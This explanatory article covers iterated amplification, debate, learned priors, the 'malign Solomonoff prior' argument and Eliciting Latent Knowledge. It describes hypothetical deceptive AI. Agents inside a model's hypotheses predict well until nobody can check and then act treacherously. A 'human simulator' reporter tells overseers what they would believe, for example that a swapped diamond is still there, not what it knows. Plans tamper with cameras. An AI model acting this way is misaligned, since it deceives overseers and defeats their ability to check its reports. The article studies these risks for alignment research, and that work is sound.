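# How iterated amplification and debate handle priors that favour the wrong world-model

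## Iterated amplification, debate and the role of a prior

Iterated amplification and debate are two methods for training a machine-learning model to answer questions whose answers people cannot find or check unaided. Both belong to scalable oversight, which is AI safety research on how a weaker evaluator can supervise a stronger model. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving those parts to copies of the model being trained. In debate, two copies of a model argue against each other in front of a human judge. Both methods let the person give the model better feedback than they could alone.

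Many models can fit the same correct answers, so good feedback alone does not determine which one training produces. That also depends on the learning system's prior, meaning its built-in preferences among models. Amplification and debate aim to improve the answers, but it is unclear whether that is enough when the prior favours the wrong model.

Researchers at OpenAI introduced both methods in 2018. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described debate in *AI safety via debate* in May, and Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) presented an implementation of iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* in October. The two ideas are closely related, as Irving and his co-authors came upon debate while trying to understand amplification better.

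### One round of amplification

Christiano and colleagues write H for the human expert, X for the model in training, and Amplify^H(X) for the expert working with several copies of the model. An "amplified human" is a person with this kind of help, or with the help of a debate. In each round, H receives a question Q and asks a subquestion whose answer would help. A copy of X answers it. H reads the answer and asks another subquestion, and after a fixed number of these H writes an answer A to Q. The pair (Q, A) becomes a training example, and X learns to give A when it receives Q directly. This makes X slightly better, so the next team, which uses copies of the new X, is slightly better too. To save human time, a separate model learns to imitate H's part of the work and produces most of the training pairs.

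One of their test problems shows the mechanism at its simplest. The task is to find where a given card ends up after 13 repetitions of a fixed shuffle of 64 cards. H can look up what a single shuffle does, and knows to split the problem by halving the number of shuffles. So H asks X where the card is after 6 shuffles, asks X again where a card starting from that position is after 6 more, and looks up the last shuffle. At the start of training, X answers at random. But H needs no help with two or three shuffles, so X learns those answers first. H can then use X's help to answer for four to seven shuffles, which X learns next, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63, where the experiment stopped.

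A short program stood in for H in this experiment, and Christiano and colleagues concede that their results leave open whether people can split up messy real questions. One such question is how two designs for a public transit system compare. H might ask copies of X about the cost, usefulness and risks of each design, and then weigh the answers. The split can be inefficient as long as H and the copies of X together do better than X does alone, because X can then learn from their answers.

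*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the name "imitative amplification" for the version in which the model copies the amplified human's answers. In other versions, the amplified human scores the model's answers. If all goes well, X ends up approximating the behaviour of an enormous team of copies of H, but it need not work the way such a team does. Training discards the tree of subquestions and keeps only the questions and answers, and Christiano and colleagues expect that X will generally reach its answers by some other procedure. They count this as an advantage, since solving the pieces of a problem separately is often slow, but it also means that nobody has specified the procedure X uses.

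### One debate

Debate uses a contest between two debaters instead of a team. Under the rules that Irving and colleagues set out, both debaters see the question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and two copies of the same model can play it repeatedly with the judge's verdicts as the reward. The method depends on the empirical assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

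Their example of counting primes shows why the bet might succeed. In a small version, the judge can add and can tell whether a single number is prime, but has no time to count. Asked how many primes there are below 16, Alice says seven, but the right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must then divide her total between the two halves of the range, and she claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. If her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to the upper one. She divides that into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob points to 12–15. She then claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob points to 14–15, and Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, and Bob wins. If Alice had said six at the start, Bob would have had no false claim to point to.

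The judge checked one number out of sixteen, and doubling the range would add only one more exchange. The full reason for an answer is a large tree of claims and supporting claims, and a debate follows a single branch of it. That branch is good evidence about the rest of the tree only if the opponent could have found any flaw in the tree. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect debaters and a judge who works in polynomial time, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the question. A judge who only checks one proposed answer can settle only questions in the smaller class NP. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later removed the framework's assumption that the honest debater can simulate exponentially many steps of computation. Debate has also been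 tested with language models, for example in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), whose title states its result.

Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, compared the two methods on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, using the example of choosing where to go on holiday. In amplification, one copy of the model looks up flight prices, another looks up climates, a third looks up travel restrictions, and the person combines the findings. In debate, one side proposes a destination and the other objects that the passport will not arrive in time. The first side replies that a faster passport service exists and costs less than the more expensive flight to the rival destination. The same considerations come up in both methods, but the judge in a debate sees only those that the two sides disagree about.

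Irving and colleagues note that after training, the model can stop once it has stated its answer, without going on to debate it. They also stress that debate doesn't restrict the internal structure of the debaters, because they want safe methods to compete with unsafe ones. Debate therefore leaves the same gap as amplification, because people control which answers are rewarded but not what kind of model gives them.

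### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Let z stand for a world-model, a set of hypotheses about how the world works from which predictions follow. Let D be the labelled data, a list of pairs (x, y) in which x is a question and y its known answer. The *prior*, P(z), is the weight a learner gives to z before seeing any data. The *likelihood*, P(D | z), is the probability that the observed answers would have had if z were true. The *posterior*, P(z | D), is the weight that z deserves once the data are in, and Bayes' theorem supplies it:

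P(z | D) = P(D | z) × P(z) / P(D)

P(D) is the same for every z, so a learner that only wants the most probable world-model can ignore it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and if the data points are independent the likelihood breaks up into one term for each of them. What is left, in the derivation that *notes on learning the prior* gives, is a rule. Choose the z that maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

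where the sum runs over every pair (x, y) in D. The winner is z*, which statisticians call the maximum a posteriori estimate.

In an invented example, a river floods in some springs. According to world-model A, floods follow heavy snowfall, and according to world-model B, they follow large releases of water from a dam upstream. In every year on record, the dam's operators made large releases exactly when snowfall was heavy, so A and B give every outcome in D the same probability and their likelihoods are equal. If the prior made B ten times as probable as A, B stays ten times as probable however many such years D contains.

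If the two instead disagree slightly, with A giving each of a thousand observed outcomes a probability of 0.90 and B giving each 0.88, the likelihood favours A by a factor of nearly six billion. This far outweighs B's prior advantage of ten to one. Enough data can outweigh the prior in this way only when the hypotheses make different predictions about the data, because otherwise the prior is the only thing that favours one over the other.

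### The prior that nobody wrote down

A neural network has no table of P(z). Engineers choose an architecture, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs fit D. Many settings of the weights would fit D, and the algorithm arrives at one of them. The network's *inductive bias* is the set of features of its architecture and training that make some functions more likely to result than others. These features act as a prior, whether or not anyone intended them to.

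Paul Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) lists some factors that might decide which model training produces when several fit the data. It may be the network with the smallest weights overall, the one that gradient descent (the usual step-by-step method of reducing error) finds most easily, or the one that works best with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. He thinks none of these comes close to the beliefs of a person who had learned everything there is to learn from D. A commenter on the post, wangscarpet, illustrated the bias with two different architectures trained on the same labelled examples. They will almost surely disagree about some inputs, and because the data are the same, the disagreement must come from the architectures.

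*You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on how data shape the inside of a network, takes this further. Two networks can do equally well on the training set but generalise differently because they compute their outputs in essentially different ways. The paper concludes that standard testing is not enough to assure the safety of widely deployed general systems. In the flood case, testing on a few spare years from the same record would also have been inadequate, since A and B would have passed or failed together.

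### Past forecasts and future questions

How much this matters depends on the questions people go on to ask. In Christiano's example, D is a set of forecasting questions from the last few years, whose outcomes are known. D* contains questions about the coming years that matter for planning, and nobody knows the answers yet.

Suppose for a moment that the new questions came from the same pool as the old ones, each picked independently and at random. Statisticians call such data IID, for "independent and identically distributed". Two models that agree across a large D would then agree on nearly all of the new questions as well, and the error rate on a held-out sample would be a fair guide to the error rate in use. A peculiar prior does little harm here on average. (On average only. When Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the comments that a model might still give a catastrophic answer very rarely,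 Christiano agreed that random sampling does not rule this out.)

Questions about coming years are *out of distribution*, meaning that they differ systematically from D and some of the regularities that held throughout D will break. For example, the dam may run under new rules next spring, with large releases in dry years. A and B then give opposite forecasts, and D contains no evidence that favours either, so the prior determines which forecast is produced.

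### What better oversight can reach

The intended model answers the question asked by reporting the information it has. If the prior favours a different model, does better oversight correct this?

Amplification and debate change the y paired with each x, or the verdict on a proposed answer. In the rule above, this changes the likelihood but not log P(z). This is sometimes enough. If an amplified human can correctly answer a question that the wrong model gets wrong, that question can go into the training data, and the wrong model's score falls relative to the intended model's, as B's did at 0.88. But a wrong model that matches the intended one on every question people can label correctly is not penalised, however careful the labelling. Christiano considers two such models: one that gives the answer its overseer would approve, regardless of what it knows, and one that relies on an agent to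 predict the data.

Irving and colleagues write that they did not design debate to solve problems of robustness or of a shift in the distribution of questions, and that they expect other methods to be necessary alongside it. Barnes made the same point to Filan with the example of a robot that walks off a cliff because it does not know what cliffs are. Debate is meant to draw out what a model knows, so it does not help when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. A wrong prior is harder to classify, because a model may know how a dam works and still not use that knowledge in its answer.

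An obvious reply is to have amplified humans label a random sample of D* and train the network on those labels, so that it never has to leave its training distribution. But a good forecast about the coming years depends on lessons from past years, and D may contain billions of examples, while a person has time to read only a few pages. A network trained directly on D has absorbed those lessons in some form, so an overseer who lacks them will often write worse labels than the network's own answers. Barnes explained that a model may rely on a rule of thumb only because it worked across all of its training data, which the judge could confirm only by going through the data again, so a debater cannot easily pass the lessons on either. Labelling D* well therefore requires putting the lessons of D into a form that people can both use and judge.

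## How a universal prior comes to favour the wrong world-model

Nobody can write down a neural network's prior, so Christiano first works out what could go wrong with *universal priors*, which mathematicians can define exactly. A universal prior gives some weight to every world-model that a computer could run, including the intended one. He argues that it will still tend to give most of its weight to models that contain an agent and rely on that agent to make the predictions. He thinks a neural network's prior is broad enough for the same thing to happen.

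### What universality guarantees

The best-known universal prior is the one that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It treats the data as a string x of bits and considers every program that a fixed general-purpose computer could run. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so short programs dominate. To predict the next bit after 0101, one compares M(01010) with M(01011).

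Solomonoff's is one universal prior among many. In general, a prior P is universal if for every computable prior Q there is a constant c, greater than zero, such that

P(x) > c × Q(x) for all x

The constant may depend on Q but not on x, so P always assigns data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Q assigns them, however long the data are. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives a closely related guarantee about *loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a prediction assigned to the actual outcome. If P is a weighted mixture of priors in which Q has weight w, the total loss of P exceeds that of Q by at most −log w on any sequence. For example, if Q takes 1,000 bits to specify and so has a weight of about 2^−1000, the total loss of P exceeds that of Q by at most about 1,000 bits, which over a billion observations averages about a millionth of a bit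 per observation.

Solomonoff priors built on different programming languages also differ by at most a constant factor. *Realism about the external world* (2026) calls this result surprisingly strong and reports that theorists therefore treat the choice of language as largely insignificant. In practice, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the mixture predicts accurately once it has enough observations from a computable source.

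A finite amount of data may never be enough. A thousand bits of extra loss would allow P to do no better than a coin toss on a thousand yes-or-no questions that Q answers correctly with certainty. The guarantee also limits only the total extra loss, so the losses can come at any time. Giving odds of one in a million to something that then happens adds about 20 bits of loss. A limit of 1,000 bits therefore allows fifty such mistakes, and all fifty could come after years of good forecasts.

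A further difficulty is that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg traces the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, one can run it and, at each step, write down a bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Anything that people build is therefore only an approximation of a universal predictor. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that such approximations do not always converge with more data, although the ideal priors do.

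Even unlimited data may not correct a biased prior in a system that acts as well as predicts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions using a universal prior. AIXI explores too little to find out where its prior is wrong, so the bias lasts indefinitely. One of the universal priors in the paper makes every action look equally good to an AIXI agent with a finite lifetime.

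### Direct and indirect models

Christiano's simplest example is a badly designed programming language in which a program does nothing interesting unless each character appears ten times in a row. The prior based on this language is still universal, but the best explanation of complicated data will probably be an interpreter for a better language followed by a program in that language.

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, illustrates this with a variant of Python called python^10. It deletes any letter or digit outside quotation marks that does not appear ten times in sequence, then runs what is left as Python. A program of 1,000 letters therefore takes 10,000 letters to write directly in python^10. But Python's *exec* command runs quoted text as code, and the quoted text keeps its normal length. The command adds only 40 letters and four punctuation marks, for a total of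 1,044 characters. For nearly every program, using *exec* gives the shortest version. Xu adds that if python^10 had some security property that Python lacked, the shortest programs would not have it, because they would all use *exec*.

A *direct model* describes the world as people believe it to be and predicts from that description. An *indirect model* first specifies something that itself works as a prior, which then predicts the data. Christiano grants that there is no sharp line between them. The thing specified is harmless if it is an interpreter, but Christiano is concerned with the case where it is an agent.

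In an invented example, the shortest direct program for some data is 1,000 bits long. Specifying an agent takes 200 bits, and encoding the data under the agent's own, better prior takes another 700, so this indirect route takes 900 bits in total. The direct route has a weight of 2^−1000 in the universal prior and the indirect route 2^−900, which is larger by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Both routes reproduce the data exactly, so their likelihoods are equal and cannot correct this.

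Which program the prior favours depends on the size of these terms. If the agent took 400 bits to specify, the prior would favour the direct program by the same factor of 2^100. If the data came from a sensor that always reads 1, the direct program might take only 20 bits, and any program that specified an agent would be longer. Christiano expects indirect models to dominate for realistic data and conventional universal priors, but he supports this with arguments rather than measured program lengths.

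His main argument is that "draw a random program" is a poor prior, even in a decent programming language, and that an intelligent agent could improve on it before seeing any data. An agent knows that it exists and has decisions to make, so it can restrict itself to hypotheses that explain why it exists and under which its choices matter. These are a tiny fraction of all programs, and ruling out the rest makes the remaining hypotheses, including the real world, more probable. Writers on the subject call this the *anthropic update*. An agent can also ask which kinds of description are likely in the first place, whereas the universal prior inherits the quirks of one programming language.

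### Two harms and a proposed cure

A wrong prior shared by everyone might seem to do no particular harm to safety. If neural networks are what works, both the AI systems that serve people's interests and those that do not will be built on them. Christiano considers this reply and rejects it, because the wrong prior may do more damage on some questions than on others. The simplest agent that predicts the data well may generalise badly to the hard questions that people care about. A system with a simple goal may never need to ask those questions. Systems that are meant to help people do need the answers, so they would be at a disadvantage. (Much of the difficulty concerns inaccessible information, which a model has but which people cannot check.)

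The other harm is treachery. Agents with very different goals can all have a reason to predict well, since good predictions keep them in use. Some goals take fewer bits to specify than others, and the prior favours the agent that predicts well and takes the fewest bits to specify, whatever its goals. Once nobody can check its predictions, such an agent has no reason to keep predicting well and may do something that people would regard as catastrophic. Christiano calls both problems huge obstructions in theory. He says it is unclear how serious either is in practice, but sees a reasonable chance that they will matter there too.

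After considering many ways to accept a wrong prior and work around the risks, Christiano came to prefer giving the outer system a prior so good that no agent inside one of its hypotheses can do better. He calls such a prior *competitive*. In the invented example, suppose the outer prior already included everything the agent could have worked out in advance, so that describing the data directly took 700 bits. Describing the data through the agent would still take 900 bits, so the prior would now favour the direct description by a factor of 2^200.

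He does not expect any neural network to use the prior that people would endorse on full reflection, because its learning is approximate and its computation is limited. His standard is that the network should not be able to learn a prior that predictably beats the one it started with. He wants this for stability, since a system with an inferior prior is always liable to slip towards a better one, regardless of whose purposes that serves, and its designers have to keep working to prevent it. To find such a prior, he proposes a scheme called "learning the prior", in which people judge candidate world-models and machine learning searches for the best one.

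### The case that the Solomonoff prior is malign

This cure is needed only if agents would take over a universal prior. Christiano first argued that they would, in a 2016 blog post about Solomonoff's prior, and Xu's post gives a fuller account.

Solomonoff's prior penalises a program for its length but not for its running time, so a short program can simulate a universe for billions of years without any extra penalty. For example, Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a few fixed rules, can be written in as little as 6 bytes of code. Xu allows 8 more bytes for a starting pattern that could give rise to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that reads off one cell at regular intervals, for a total of 16. He considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range. He guesses that the observations behind an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information, so any program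 that fits them would be much longer than the code needed for such a universe.

Life in that universe may spread and control much of it. Its inhabitants might then discover that their physics is a very short program, and that people in some other world could be using Solomonoff's prior to make decisions. Whatever they do to the cell that the program reads will count as a prediction in that other world. If they want influence there, they can work out what the other world's data look like and reproduce them accurately, so that their program keeps its weight, then change the next prediction when an important decision depends on it.

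Xu also estimates how many bits they save by concentrating on the worlds and decisions that matter to them. Perhaps one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours theirs, and perhaps one decision in a thousand is important, so ignoring the rest saves them 30 to 40 bits. That is less than the 80 bits needed to specify even a 10-byte universe. But the intended model also has to specify a universe, ours, and then locate the right sensor in it, so only the difference between the two models' totals matters.

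Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly for a while and then turns malign need not be longer than one which simply predicts correctly. The agents decide to change their behaviour during the simulation, so the change doesn't have to be written into the program and adds no length. Xu also argues that agents with different goals would not necessarily cancel each other out, because weight falls exponentially with length, so the simplest universe containing such agents may well dominate the rest.

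Michael Cohen raised a different problem in the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. The inhabitants can study their physics, but they cannot observe which events in their world the program outputs. In his example, each of 80 instructions in the underlying machine might write a 0, a 1 or nothing, which leaves 3^80 possibilities that no experiment inside the world can narrow down. Cohen concluded that the inhabitants' intelligence does not help them guess better than chance.

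Christiano replied that the agents do not have to pick one channel. They could write their message in many places at once, such as the most energetic events in their universe or star-sized clumps of matter. The intended model has to read its data from one particular camera on Earth, and he thinks hardly any simple rule for reading a universe would pick out that camera. Cohen showed that control is difficult for the agents, but whether it is more difficult than locating the camera is unknown, because neither difficulty is known.

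### Whether it is an attack at all

Cole Wyeth long doubted the argument for another reason. If Solomonoff's method is the right way to reason, and it gives a high probability to our being in a simulation whose makers may interfere, then we should think this likely too. On this view, the high probability is an uncomfortable but correct conclusion rather than the result of an attack on the prior.

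In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth partly withdraws this. The post compares two imaginary universes, Predictoria, where someone is using the prior to make decisions, and Adversaria, whose inhabitants simulate Predictoria in order to influence it. It quotes Wei Dai's argument that the real and simulated Predictoria need descriptions of about the same length. Both require the same laws of physics. The real one also requires its starting conditions and a pointer to the place where the observations occur, while the simulated one requires Adversaria's starting conditions and a pointer to the simulation. Adversaria's technology and plans add nothing to the description, because running the program produces them.

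The argument about pointers changed Wyeth's mind. Solomonoff's method doesn't assume that a computer somewhere in the world is running it. Under its prior, the observations could come from the inside of a star or from a cloud of dust, so a direct model needs extra bits to specify that they come from a sensor attached to a reasoner. Adversaria's inhabitants are interested only in decision-makers, so a model that goes through them needs few of these bits. People know without any data that anyone who reasons about a universe is part of it. The prior leaves this out, and Wyeth now accepts that this error may give an attacker an advantage.

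Wyeth still thinks that the Adversaria hypothesis requires many things to be true. Adversaria must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there fairly early, because a very late moment takes many bits to specify. The inhabitants must care strongly about other universes, have enormous computing power and perhaps coordinate with rivals who want something else. Even then, the hypothesis starts with no overwhelming advantage, and it loses weight each time the inhabitants could interfere but don't. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

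An earlier post, *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017), explains why adding the missing assumption may not be enough. Suppose that people build a predictor that does assume it is running somewhere in the world. Aliens could build many predictors of the same kind, feed them the data the human one receives, and then continue with bits of their own choosing. Most of the predictors that have received those data would then belong to aliens. A predictor estimating which of them it is should therefore predict the aliens' bits.

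This is a problem for the idea of a competitive prior. If a system's prior is as good as any agent's, no agent can exploit it, but the system may still reach the manipulated conclusion by its own reasoning. Christiano thinks an agent inside a hypothesis has no reason to give the real world more probability than the right prior would. He has also said that he wanted to leave the simulation argument aside because it complicates the matter so much. The 2017 post discusses giving more weight to predictors whose decisions affect more of the universe, as the real predictor's presumably do. That would require a correct measure of importance before the predictor has learned anything, and the post expresses pessimism about finding one.

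David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, drops Solomonoff's prior. In his story, people ask an honest, highly intelligent oracle whether their president will look back with approval on a war with some aliens, or on giving in to their demands. The oracle recommends giving in, because simulations of such a moment take few resources to run and probably outnumber real ones, and the likely simulators would reward giving in. Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for a probability. People should have asked for probabilities weighted by what is at stake, since the decision matters far more if the world is real than if it is a short simulation. He concedes that the problem is unlikely to have practical consequences for some time.

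If Matolcsi is right, part of the problem lies in how people use the predictions, and a better prior would not remove that part.

### Limits on computation

The malign argument relies heavily on programs that can run without a time limit. The *speed prior* adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of a program's running time. This would penalise programs that simulate a universe until it produces a civilisation, which then simulates other universes.

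Penalizing running time may not be enough to exclude malign programs. The 2017 post notes that a program can quickly reason about aliens in the abstract without simulating any. A commenter wonders how such a program could know which message to output without simulating them. Xu also reports Evan Hubinger's argument that a fast program may itself run slower ones. For example, a program might classify images quickly by searching for a neural network and then using it. Requiring the search to find a fast network could take more time than that network would save, so some wasted computation would remain, and a malign process could use it.

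In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that limits on computation also constrain the agents inside a program. These agents can influence Solomonoff's prior, but they cannot predict it, because it is uncomputable and they therefore cannot simulate anyone who uses it. At most they can simulate people who use a practical approximation. Such an approximation would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates an entire universe, including irrelevant galaxies, is extremely slow, so the agents cannot influence the approximation.

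One commenter replied that influence does not require a full simulation. An expert who advises a government alongside nine others can guess which signals will win its trust without building a copy of the government to test them. On this view, an agent only has to predict more efficiently than the method that contains it. The commenter conceded that a method that already used its computing power as well as possible would be safe. This is Christiano's competitive prior with computing time also taken into account. Nostalgebraist answered that an idealised theory can be wrong about the main effect as well as the details. For example, a theory of air flow that leaves out the thin layer next to an aeroplane's wing gets the forces on the wing wrong.

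The discussion of Wyeth's post includes a version that a computer could in principle run. It considers only programs below a certain length that finish within a certain time, and weights them equally. A commenter who prefers this version points out that it still guarantees a bound on total loss relative to any efficient predictor within those limits. Another replies that our universe takes far too much computation to be among the programs, so none of them describes the world as science does. The method would instead find a good predictor by brute force, and that predictor might have goals. It could predict accurately, staying well within the guarantee, until a single false prediction would serve those goals. The first commenter disputes that such a predictor would dominate, since a predictor that runs another program is rarely the shortest way to write that program.

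### From programs to neural networks

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* treats language models as approximations to Solomonoff's method, but Sterkenburg is sceptical of the method as an ideal for machine learning. Every learning algorithm relies on restrictive assumptions that suit some circumstances and fail in others, so a claim about Solomonoff's method does not automatically hold for a particular kind of network.

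The problem may depend partly on how freely a network can repeat a computation. The 2017 post says that a sufficiently large convolutional network, which applies the same weights at many positions in an image, could simulate the Game of Life and would have the same problem as Solomonoff's prior. It also reports Christiano's view that networks without shared weights are probably benign. Each step in such a network needs its own weights, so a longer simulation takes more weights to specify. This reasoning does not apply to language models, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text.

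A review of Xu's post argues that the danger extends to neural networks and to speed priors. According to the reviewer, the danger requires a system that prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and can reason well enough to work out which civilisations might be simulating it. The reviewer warns against relying on weak reasoning for protection, since that protection disappears as systems improve. A commenter finds this chain of thought unlike human reasoning, in which vivid, concrete things usually outweigh remote hypotheses. The reviewer answers that people sometimes act against their instincts because they believe in heaven and hell.

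Christiano's own concern about networks requires only that training finds an internal procedure that pursues a goal and predicts better than the network's built-in bias would. It does not depend on other universes. Applying the calculation from the invented example would require knowing how hard it is for a network to represent such a procedure and how much better the data then fit. Researchers do not yet understand the space of network weights well enough to calculate either number, so the argument shows how a network could come to favour an indirect model but gives no estimate of how often one will. If the training data are answers that people have labelled, one candidate that is easy to represent is a model of the people who do the labelling.

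## Why a model may predict its overseer instead of reporting what it knows

If people reward a model for matching their own answers, it can earn the reward either by reporting what it knows or by predicting what they would say. On questions they would get wrong, a model that predicts them gives their wrong answer, even if it has the information to answer correctly. Christiano argues that training may well produce such a model, and that neither amplification nor debate prevents this.

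### Information that training cannot check

A model that predicts what Alice will say next may represent her thoughts in detail, because her thoughts explain her words. People can compare its predictions with what Alice goes on to say, but they cannot check a description of what she is thinking. Christiano calls information *accessible* if people can check it themselves with the help of other accessible information, or if the simplest model that gives them something checkable also happens to provide it. For example, a simulation accurate enough to predict tomorrow might also work when run for a year. All other information is *inaccessible*.

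Alice's thoughts probably fall into this category. A model that outputs her words would need extra machinery to describe her thoughts in plain language, and rewarding it for correct predictions does not select for that machinery. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives the example of a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts the positions many days ahead, but they still have no theory of why the planets move as they do.

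Many facts that people care about are hard to check in this way. For example, it is harder to establish who really controls the money in a bank account than to read the statement. It is also harder to test whether an argument is correct than whether it is convincing. Christiano compares relying on checkable facts alone to running a company entirely by A/B tests, which compare two versions of something on a measurable result. The company would erode whatever it could not measure, such as its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code.

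### Two models with the same score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this concern into a research problem for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's organisation. A model's latent knowledge is information it uses in its computation but does not report. The problem, usually called ELK, is how to train the model to report this information.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for a person to operate. A *predictor* takes the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they would approve. The search may find a plan that protects the diamond, but it may also find one that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers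 with the camera. A predictor that correctly forecasts the footage after tampering must have represented the tampering somewhere. The researchers therefore add a *reporter*, another part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

To see what the reporter might learn, Christiano and his co-authors assume that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, and if some of the values are known, one can calculate probabilities for the rest. Real predictors are messier, but they want a training method that would work even if a predictor were this simple. The two Bayes nets have different variables: the predictor's might record what is at each point in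 space, while a person's records only whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country.

The intended reporter, called the direct translator, finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and describes its position in the person's terms. The overseer-predicting reporter, called the human simulator, takes only the actions and footage from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. If a robber has swapped the diamond for a convincing fake, the intended reporter answers that the diamond is gone, and the overseer-predicting reporter answers that it is still there.

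The training data contain only cases that people could label correctly. A reporter that predicts the overseer's answer therefore fits the data as well as the intended reporter, which says what the model knows, and the network's prior determines which one training finds. Any mistake in the labels favours the overseer-predicting reporter, because it reproduces the mistake, while the intended reporter gives the true answer and is penalised for it.

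Many researchers expect training to produce the intended reporter anyway. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano gives his impression from seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers that a large fraction of those who are optimistic about alignment expect to find some way of getting sufficiently capable models to report their beliefs honestly. This hope is reasonable because the predictor has already inferred what is going on, and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer. But whether training favours this way of answering depends on how much complexity or computation each reporter requires.

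### What each model costs

In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), Christiano uses invented figures to compare how many bits it takes to specify a model that predicts the labels and the intended model. Both contain the same world-model, which takes a trillion bits and already includes the people who label the data. To predict the labels, a model only has to pick out the part of its world-model that represents what those people write down, for which Christiano allows 1,000 bits. The intended model needs rules for translating between its world-model and natural language. He allows 10,000 bits for these, because the meanings of words contain a lot of detail that can't be compressed.

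Under a prior that halves a model's weight for every extra bit, the difference of 9,000 bits makes the overseer-predicting model 2^9,000 times as probable as the intended one, even though 9,000 is tiny compared with a trillion.

The intended model might be able to borrow its translation from the people in the world-model, since they understand language. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), Evan Hubinger, who worked on the problem with Christiano, finds it very plausible that this would close the gap, but he describes two situations in which it would not. The world-model might represent people as collections of neurons, which would make it hard to read off what a word means. Or it might represent the way people reason in words, including their errors and biases. The simplest way to borrow from this would copy the errors too, and the result would behave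 just like a model that predicts people.

The problem can arise even if a model has no other reason to represent people. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano describes a person's world-model by a set of possible histories s, a probability distribution P over them, and a function O that gives the observations each history would produce. Given some footage ω, a person who reasoned perfectly would answer a question q with

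HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

In words, the person works out which histories could have produced the footage and reads the answer off from those. The AI has its own histories, probabilities and observation function, written with primes. A correspondence c converts its histories into the person's, so the intended answer is

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

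A person may think in terms of solid objects, for example, while the AI models the world as small parts that can move from one object to another. To say how many objects are in a bag, the AI needs c to group the parts. A model that gives the intended answer must therefore contain c, while a model that gives HumanAnswer must contain the person's world-model, and c may well be larger. Christiano uses the case to show a difficulty he also expects in more realistic settings. He does not think human thought really works like this, and he is not very confident that c would be larger.

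The intended model, which reports what it knows, may need less computing time than one that predicts its overseer. A model that predicts its overseer has to work out what happened and then what a person would make of it, while the intended model only has to work out what happened and translate that into an answer. Training could in principle use this difference, though Christiano warns against simply preferring the fastest model. A preference for simple models seems important for learning well, so a system trained without it might not be competitive.

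### How far a stronger overseer helps

A better-informed overseer can catch some models that predict their overseer. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who operates the vault, tries to fool an observer watching the footage, and then labels the footage truthfully. Suppose the camera system has a hundred software flaws. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. The observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that predicts the observer now gives the wrong answer and is penalised.

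But the observer would have understood flaw 9 if someone had pointed it out. A reporter matches the operator's labels if it predicts what a person would conclude after checking all hundred flaws. Such a reporter fails only when the system exploits something no person understands, such as a physical effect in transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

Amplification and debate could teach people about the transistors. For the sake of argument, Christiano and his co-authors assume that both methods work and produce honest assistants, which help people consider new hypotheses and understand more. People could then label many more situations correctly. But a reporter that predicted the assisted people would again match every label, and would differ from the intended reporter only in situations that even assisted people misunderstand.

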